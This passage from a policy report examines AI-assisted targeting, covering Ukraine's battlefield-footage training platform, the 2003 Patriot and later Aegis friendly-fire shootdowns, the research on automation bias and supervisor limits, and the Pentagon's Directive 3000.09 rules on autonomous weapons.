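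The number of confirmed strikes nearly doubled in early 2026, but this does not fill the gap because the increase may reflect more drones, more crews or more complete reporting. Accurate strikes on the wrong target may also be counted as successes.

Andreasen also gives a reason for caution about aim. Experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the last part of an attack by hand because they get more kills that way than with automatic tracking. A good pilot can also notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. He recommends recording how the guidance performs so that battlefield results can improve the next model. Those records would be much more like a takeover log than a collection of successful strikes.

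For a convincing test, researchers would train the same model twice, once with combat footage and once without. They would run both versions on later video from a part of the front absent from both training sets, with civilian traffic included, and count both false alarms and targets found. Companies on the ministry's platform can validate their models there, but if they use footage from the same archive, the results may show little about how the models perform on places and people the archive leaves out.

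### The people in the footage and those who label it

The soldier in the April videos had no say in whether anyone filmed his death, submitted it for points or stored it. The surveillance drone zoomed in on his face. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry anonymises its data and delays their release to avoid endangering personnel who are still fighting. These measures protect Ukrainian crews, but it is unclear whether anyone blurs the faces of dead Russians. Blurring them would probably make little difference to a recognition model, since a drone at a distance identifies a soldier by outline and equipment.

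If a drone killed someone who was trying to surrender, deleting the uploaded video might destroy the only evidence. The ministry could keep the originals for investigators and remove identifiable people from the copies used in training.

Annotators have to look at this material closely and often repeatedly. One person spending ten seconds on each of the ministry's five million frames would need almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Software can shorten the job by suggesting labels, but someone still has to check them. The public descriptions of Avengers Labs, the Dataroom and EView do not identify the annotators or mention any psychological support for them. Social media moderators do comparable work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had suffered psychological harm from it. Employers could reduce the exposure by giving annotators still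 frames from before the impact, which are enough to teach a model to recognise a vehicle.

### Sharing the data abroad

The ministry opened its data to allies because it wants better software quickly. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said Ukraine would benefit from faster development of models it could use against Russia. Reuters adds that Kyiv wants to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of the war. Ukraine cannot match Russia's output of shells and missiles, but it has combat data that other countries want. Private companies could hardly build a comparable dataset themselves.

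Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026, and in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

The main safeguard is keeping the data on the ministry's platform. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers can train on the data but "cannot copy or extract the data itself". He added that outside firms audit the platform's security every year. The ministry also screens applicants for Russian owners, businesses in Russia, international sanctions and activity in occupied territory.

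These measures mainly keep the footage away from Russia and have less effect on what a company does with a finished model. None of the admission criteria on the ministry's website concerns the model's purpose, though the full terms are in a Cabinet resolution of March 2026. The British agreement, published as the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, promises "trusted safeguards on data, IP and export controls" but is not legally binding. It also allows the two countries to extend the results to other allies.

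The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes an early project in which a system trained with Ukrainian data will use buried fibre-optic cables to protect a British defence site from protesters as well as hostile spies. The cables sense vibration, so the project presumably doesn't use strike videos. But people who accepted the collection of wartime data as necessary for national survival might object to its use against demonstrators in Britain.

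Critics of the wider effort have two main concerns. The first is that ePoints turn killing into a contest with prizes, which academics examine in Mills's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine*. Fedorov described setting the point values as "pretty much emotionless", and defended the scheme by arguing that Russian soldiers who are not stopped will kill Ukrainian troops and then civilians. The second concern is that the trained models could lead to automated targeting without human oversight, which the International Committee of the Red Cross opposes. CEPA acknowledges unsettled questions about accountability and target verification, but supports sharing the data and argues for writing strong rules while the technology is reaching the front.

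The OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes Avengers Labs as a hazard because reports describe no actual harm so far. The lack of reported harm is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot connect a particular strike with a model trained on the platform. A harmful error might therefore never appear in such a database.

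Officials answer the concern about oversight by pointing to the operator. Myronenko says the software detects a target and recommends an attack, but the operator decides. The ministry gives two common uses for models trained on its frames. In the first, which fits Myronenko's description, a person picks the target and the drone steers itself at the end of the flight. In the second, a drone enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic only allows the drone to report what it finds, Myronenko's assurance holds. If it allows the drone to attack, the person decides before anyone has seen the target, and the model's training data largely determine what the drone will treat as a target.

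## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and why supervisors miss errors

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Patriot is decades older than the drones now in training, and it doesn't learn. Its computer classifies objects by fixed rules about how they fly and whether they return a signal identifying them as friendly. But its crews had the same job as the supervisor of a modern autonomous weapon, which was to watch software that was nearly always right and stop it when it was wrong. Investigators in Britain and the United States later worked out in unusual detail why the crews didn't stop it.

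### Approval and veto in one weapon

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

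A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Patriot covers lower airspace, where both enemy missiles and friendly aircraft fly. In his early studies, Hawley advised against using automatic mode on aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

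The Army came to trust the Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception. After the war, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience levels. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this kind of reliance on automation, but the people he spoke to ignored his advice.

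### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The RAF identifies its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes what happened next.

The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their missile killed both airmen instantly.

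Several checks could have prevented the shot.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
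| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado fitted them |
| The crew's judgement | Training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |

The crew could hardly have made up for the other failures, because they had only a symbol on a screen, no reply to their signal and no wider picture of the airspace to check it against. A report in FlightGlobal describes them as "newly trained", while the Ministry describes them as fully trained. Both may be accurate, because a crew can complete a course that doesn't cover the problem they later face.

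The inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But a crew that waits may die if the missile is real. Narrower classification rules, based on the weapons Iraq actually had, would have spared the crew the choice between firing and waiting.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers onto standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

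On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the account by US Central Command, which ran the war:

1. A Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre.
2. The command centre also designated the track as a missile.
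3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that it was the target.
4. The agreement made all three groups more confident.
5. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step. He says the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the safeguard added after the first accident helped cause the second, because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The mistaken command that set a US Navy drone boat moving in 2025 worked in a similar way.

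The two accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Hawley writes that interference between radars had created a track for a missile that did not exist. The Patriot missile flew towards the track, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

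The agreement between the batteries was therefore much less reassuring than it seemed. If two independent radars each mistake an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 times, both will make the mistake once in a million times. But if the same interference fools both, the second report adds almost no evidence. The operators treated it as confirmation, and nothing in Central Command's summary suggests that their displays warned them that the two reports might share an error.

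### A small error rate and few real enemies

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. Patriot shot down two of them, a low rate of one in 20,500. Its error rate per engagement was much higher. It fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, by including a case in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto him.

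The panel concluded that the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, took away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot did not launch again during the invasion. The restriction prevented another friendly shootdown, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. A similar restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

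The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It also taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

Hawley doubts that the changes went far enough. Courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of later software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when the test departed from its script. He doesn't say how often, so his account doesn't show whether the mistakes became rarer.

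Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out recommendations to check each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and to make the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. These measures don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake within a minute.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

Experiments show that people accept bad advice from a machine even when nobody has trained them to trust it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to problems, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted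 it.

The students missed some problems because the machine gave no alert, and they also followed its instructions when they were wrong. The Patriot crews made the second mistake. Someone supervising a self-driving vehicle that hasn't detected a ditch is more likely to make the first.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to Patriot's in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

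These were members of the public answering a survey, and they were in no danger. But if soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make matters worse by teaching crews enough to trust the software but not enough to question it. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people's choices were affected by how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The Patriot crews had a hard task, and they were told in training that the system advising them was highly reliable.

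### Attention when errors are rare

A supervisor also has to be paying attention when the error occurs. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the problem in an email that reached Hawley: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. Within the first half hour of a two-hour watch, they began to miss noticeably more of the double steps.

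People are more likely to miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of them. When only one image in 100 did, they stopped looking sooner and missed 30 percent.

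This limits how much better software improves the safety of an autonomous weapon. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a supervisor misses 7 percent of them, so seven get through. Better software makes only ten errors, but the supervisor now misses 30 percent, so three get through. The number of errors that get through falls by a factor of about two, instead of ten. The miss rates come from a different task, so the exact figures would not carry over to weapons. But a programme that multiplies its lower error rate by its supervisor's old miss rate will overestimate how safe the weapon has become.

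### Time needed to regain control

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to take control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. They took between about two seconds and more than 25, typically about four and a half, or about six if they had been reading.

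A driver can grip the wheel quickly but not yet understand what is happening on the road. Slow responses also matter more than typical ones. If an operator usually responds in five seconds but occasionally needs 25, a design that allows ten seconds will sometimes leave the machine without effective supervision. These drivers also knew that they might be asked to take over, whereas Patriot crews had no sign from the system that it had made a mistake.

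The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to respond, far longer than most of the drivers needed. The crew lacked information that could have contradicted the computer, and more time would have helped mainly because the Tornado's path was changing. Requiring that operators have a certain number of seconds therefore helps little unless they can use that time to get new information.

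### Several machines at once

Each additional machine divides the supervisor's attention further. Cummings and Guerlain tested this with 42 US Navy personnel in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. The researchers suggested that performance declines once operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

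Olsen and Goodrich (2003) offered a simple way to estimate the limit in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. In simplified notation,

$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

*F* is the number of machines one person can handle, *N* is the time a machine can safely go without attention, and *I* is the time the person spends on it when it needs help. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and each check takes 30, one person can handle four drones. Later researchers added the time a machine spends waiting for its turn. If that averages 15 seconds, the same person can handle three.

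The formula, which its inventors call the fan-out estimate, works best for machines that need help at predictable intervals. Suppose instead that each of eight drones needs urgent help in 5 percent of minutes, independently of the others. At least two will need it in the same minute about 6 percent of the time, and at least one will have to wait. Jamming or a shared software fault would make this worse, because all eight could fail together. The estimate can therefore show that a person has enough time for routine work, but it is of little use for judging whether they could handle rare emergencies.

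Lawmakers are now discussing the same problem. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn telling a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Her argument was not based on measurements, but the Navy experiment had already found a limit for one task, with software far less capable than today's.

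### The Navy's Aegis system

Aegis does much the same job for American cruisers and destroyers as Patriot does on land. It tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically. Writers on automation have often preferred the Navy's approach to the Army's. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a ship's captain decides in advance which threats Aegis may engage automatically and which need a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, November 2024) contrasts the Army's trust in Patriot with the closer human control that the Navy kept over Aegis.

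A month later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the identification system had repeatedly failed and that the data link with friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the identification fault. The returning aircraft appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

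The captain approved the shots, so a person was in the loop. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's finding that his decision was wrong given all the information available. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, which left little time to practise together.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after the shooting started, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so the order came too late to protect either aircraft. The first crew ejected just before impact and survived. The second crew saw the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

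Aegis had also been involved in a much worse mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but the crew reported it descending as if to attack. Ding traces part of the confusion to the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work out the change by comparing readings during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show the change. Another explanation is that the computer reassigned the airliner's track number to a Navy aircraft that was landing, so the crew read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

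| Shootdown | What the system showed | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Aegis) | A climbing aircraft | Reported that it was descending, and fired | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 (Patriot) | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted the classification, and fired | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 (Patriot) | A ballistic missile | Made the launchers ready, or ordered a launch | 1 |
| F/A-18, 2024 (Aegis) | An unknown contact | Took it for a cruise missile, and fired | 0 |

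These cases show that keeping a person in charge of the shot is not enough to prevent mistakes. In 2003, people trusted a wrong classification. On the Gettysburg, the crew thought their equipment was working when it wasn't, and the published accounts mention no alarm that warned them. The cases don't establish whether Patriot is safer or more dangerous than Aegis, because they come from different wars and nobody has published comparable figures for the number of decisions each system made.

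People also shoot at friendly aircraft without any known help from automation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that investigators suspected a Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A fair judgement of automated weapons has to compare them with people, who also make mistakes.

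### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident in a similar way. The operator had only limited control but was the last person who might have prevented the accident. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation that built it.

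As an example, Ding cites the official report on the Vincennes, which refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He adds that the military officers who usually staff such investigations have reason to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

An Army board likewise recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew by then that the target was an F/A-18, whereas the crews had done what they learned in training and from their commanders. In the end, Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the operators responsible.

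The Gettysburg case only partly fits Elish's argument. The investigation held the captain responsible, and the Navy relieved him of command, although The Washington Times reports that this came after a standard two-year tour. But the Navy also found that the identification fault affected other ships, and it spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The regional fleet commander wrote that he had failed to assess the risk properly. The captain also had several indications that the aircraft were friendly, so he had more opportunity to avoid the mistake than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

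Operators can deserve some blame even when a system is badly designed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. She chose to watch the show, though Uber had put her alone in a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

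Blaming only the operator also leaves the underlying faults uncorrected. Reprimanding the tactical director would not have removed ghost tracks or shown him which mode the batteries were in. There is therefore a practical reason to investigate the designers and commanders too, whatever their legal duties.

### Whether better supervision is possible

The main reply to this pessimism is that the crews of 2003 had poor training, poor displays and little information, all of which an army can improve. Some fixes are simple. The Vincennes crew were wrong about whether the aircraft was climbing, and an arrow would have shown them. A prominent display of the batteries' mode might have stopped the tactical director from giving his order. Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because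 it had already spent the money.

Developers are more likely to find such faults if they involve operators before the design is final. Ding contrasts Patriot and Aegis with flight-planning software that an Air Force team developed through repeated trials with its users. When the 2021 evacuation of Kabul overloaded the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours. Planning flights is much less dangerous than choosing targets, so the example supports involving users early but doesn't prove that this would make weapons safe.

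Training can help if it includes cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley recommends "tough cases" over rote drills, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to look again. Trainers could also insert false targets into routine shifts, as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray screening. Operators would then see errors more often, and trainers could measure how many they catch. These tests would have to be kept well away from live launchers.

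Letting people correct their mistakes may also help. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could change their previous answer, because many misses were hasty button presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the misses persisted in a harder task resembling baggage screening. A Patriot operator can correct a mistake by aborting the missile, but only if new information arrives before impact.

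Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning can complicate supervision, and that operators may trust a machine too little as well as too much. A crew that rejects correct warnings could let a ballistic missile through. Any test of supervision therefore has to count both the false targets that operators correctly reject and the real ones they wrongly reject.

Time is the firmest limit on supervision. If operators need 20 seconds to check a target and have only ten, neither training nor a clearer screen is likely to close the gap. Designers can start the check earlier, narrow what the weapon may attack, or accept that it is working without effective supervision. Hawley accepts the last option for a mass attack by ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. For other uses, he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people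 to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his view, such a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

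## What the Pentagon and other governments require before fielding

Before a crew uses an autonomous weapon, other people decide how to test it, what it may attack and whether it needs a supervisor. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs those decisions.

### The version in force

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits.

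On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In mid-August *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name for itself), still showed the January 2023 text unchanged. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

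The memorandum's stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after it appeared, Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the survey on automation bias, is less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first. However, the Navy bought drone boats while their autonomy was still in testing, which is a reason to be less trusting.

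### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that fires unless an operator stops it is still autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

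A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. A drone ordered to attack three particular tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone is autonomous if ordered to attack any tank of that model in a valley. The Air Force's drone wingman counted as semi-autonomous in July, when an operator assigned it one track.

Crew tactics can also decide a weapon's category. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile will detect only the selected targets. A careless launch into crowded airspace can break that condition even if the missile's software is unchanged.

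The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not have covered DARPA's self-driving trucks or an unarmed drone boat that capsizes a towboat. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out software that only recommends targets. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close a gap, because an operator who approves every recommendation without checking adds little to the software's decision. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a narrower update.

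The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment hours before the weapon strikes, by choosing where and when to release it. The directive therefore doesn't require an operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the update dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

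### Testing and the two senior reviews

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests should give confidence that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so it must end the attack once it can no longer stay within those limits.

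Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
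| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Corrections | No separate requirement | The programme has shown that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
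| Law | Preliminary legal review | Legal review |

The first review can stop a bad idea before a programme has spent much money and acquired supporters. The second requires results instead of plans. Much of the activity this report describes takes place between the two reviews, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An exercise such as Emerald Flag therefore doesn't need the second approval, even though the drones fly with military units. Any operational use requires that approval, even if the Pentagon still calls the weapon a prototype.

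Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through a review or would have to. Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable, but the Pentagon could publish the number of approvals and refusals without revealing those weaknesses.

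### Exceptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or mass attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
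- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The exception for bases and crewed platforms exists because asking permission for each shot could get people killed. It describes weapons like Patriot in automatic mode. But the Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel whether or not anyone is inside, so a new weapon with Patriot's job could skip the senior reviews despite Patriot's record in 2003.

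The exception for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. It doesn't require the attack to be sudden or large, and no crew's life depends on a fast response. An armed drone boat guarding other drone boats could qualify even if its supervisor had several minutes to assess each target.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but the waiver removes the officials who would check whether the testing was good enough. The waiver provision sets no expiry date, and Harvard's clinic criticises the lack of transparency about the waiver. Ukraine's experience with evasive Shaheds suggests that wartime threats can require a response before three officials can meet, but a waiver that lapsed after six months would allow that response and force someone to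 look at the results.

Pressure to approve weapons quickly is growing in at least one area, counter-drone defense. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel, but through the task force's own legal adviser. Drone flights over American bases are a real danger, but if officials must report refusals and not hasty approvals, they have a reason to approve. Many weapons for defending bases would also fall under an exception, so these ordinary approvals are their main check.

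### No error rate and no rule for removing the supervisor

The directive doesn't give a maximum error rate. It tells one under secretary to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but doesn't specify any. In its glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

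There is a good reason the directive sets no single acceptable error rate for all weapons. A rate that is tolerable in a weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea would be intolerable in one that hunts trucks on a road used by civilians. But officials could set a rate for each weapon and mission, and the directive doesn't require them to. Two programmes with very different records could therefore both pass, and if officials lowered the standard because a programme was behind schedule, the approval wouldn't show it.

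The directive also lacks a rule for when a supervisor may leave. The closest provision bars the senior commanders who run military operations from using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exceptions without specific approval. For example, if an automatic gun guarded a base under supervision and a commander wanted to leave its console empty at night, three officials would have to approve the change because the gun would no longer fit its exception. The directive doesn't specify how many hours of supervised operation those officials should see, how low the takeover rate should be or whether the gun should first outperform a human crew.

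Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if it is designed to let operators step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a short-staffed unit gives one person 16 weapons to supervise instead of four, the weapons still count as operator-supervised because their design has not changed.

### Certifying software that keeps changing

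A certificate covers the version that the testers examined. The directive therefore requires programmes to keep collecting data after the first operational tests and to test each later change for damage to "critical safety features". It emphasises the system's operating states, such as being under tow, patrolling or attacking. A state transition matrix sets out how the system can pass from one state to another. New states need their own tests, and a change to the matrix may require repeating operational tests of the whole system.

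This approach would work well for finding the fault in the Navy's drone boat, which switched from neutral to autonomy mode while under tow. Testers could look for that transition and try to trigger it. The approach works less well for neural networks, because retraining can change what a network recognises without changing any state or transition.

An average score can hide such a change. Suppose the approved version of a recognition model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the retrained version gets 970. The new version may have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If all 20 new mistakes are on images of ambulances, the new version is more dangerous. Testers need to look at which answers changed as well as how many.

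A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved, but the directive doesn't define that word. A company that retrains its model every night, as Scout AI does at its range, may never make a substantial change on any one night and still have a very different model after six months. Comparing each new version with the approved version, instead of the previous night's, would show the accumulated change.

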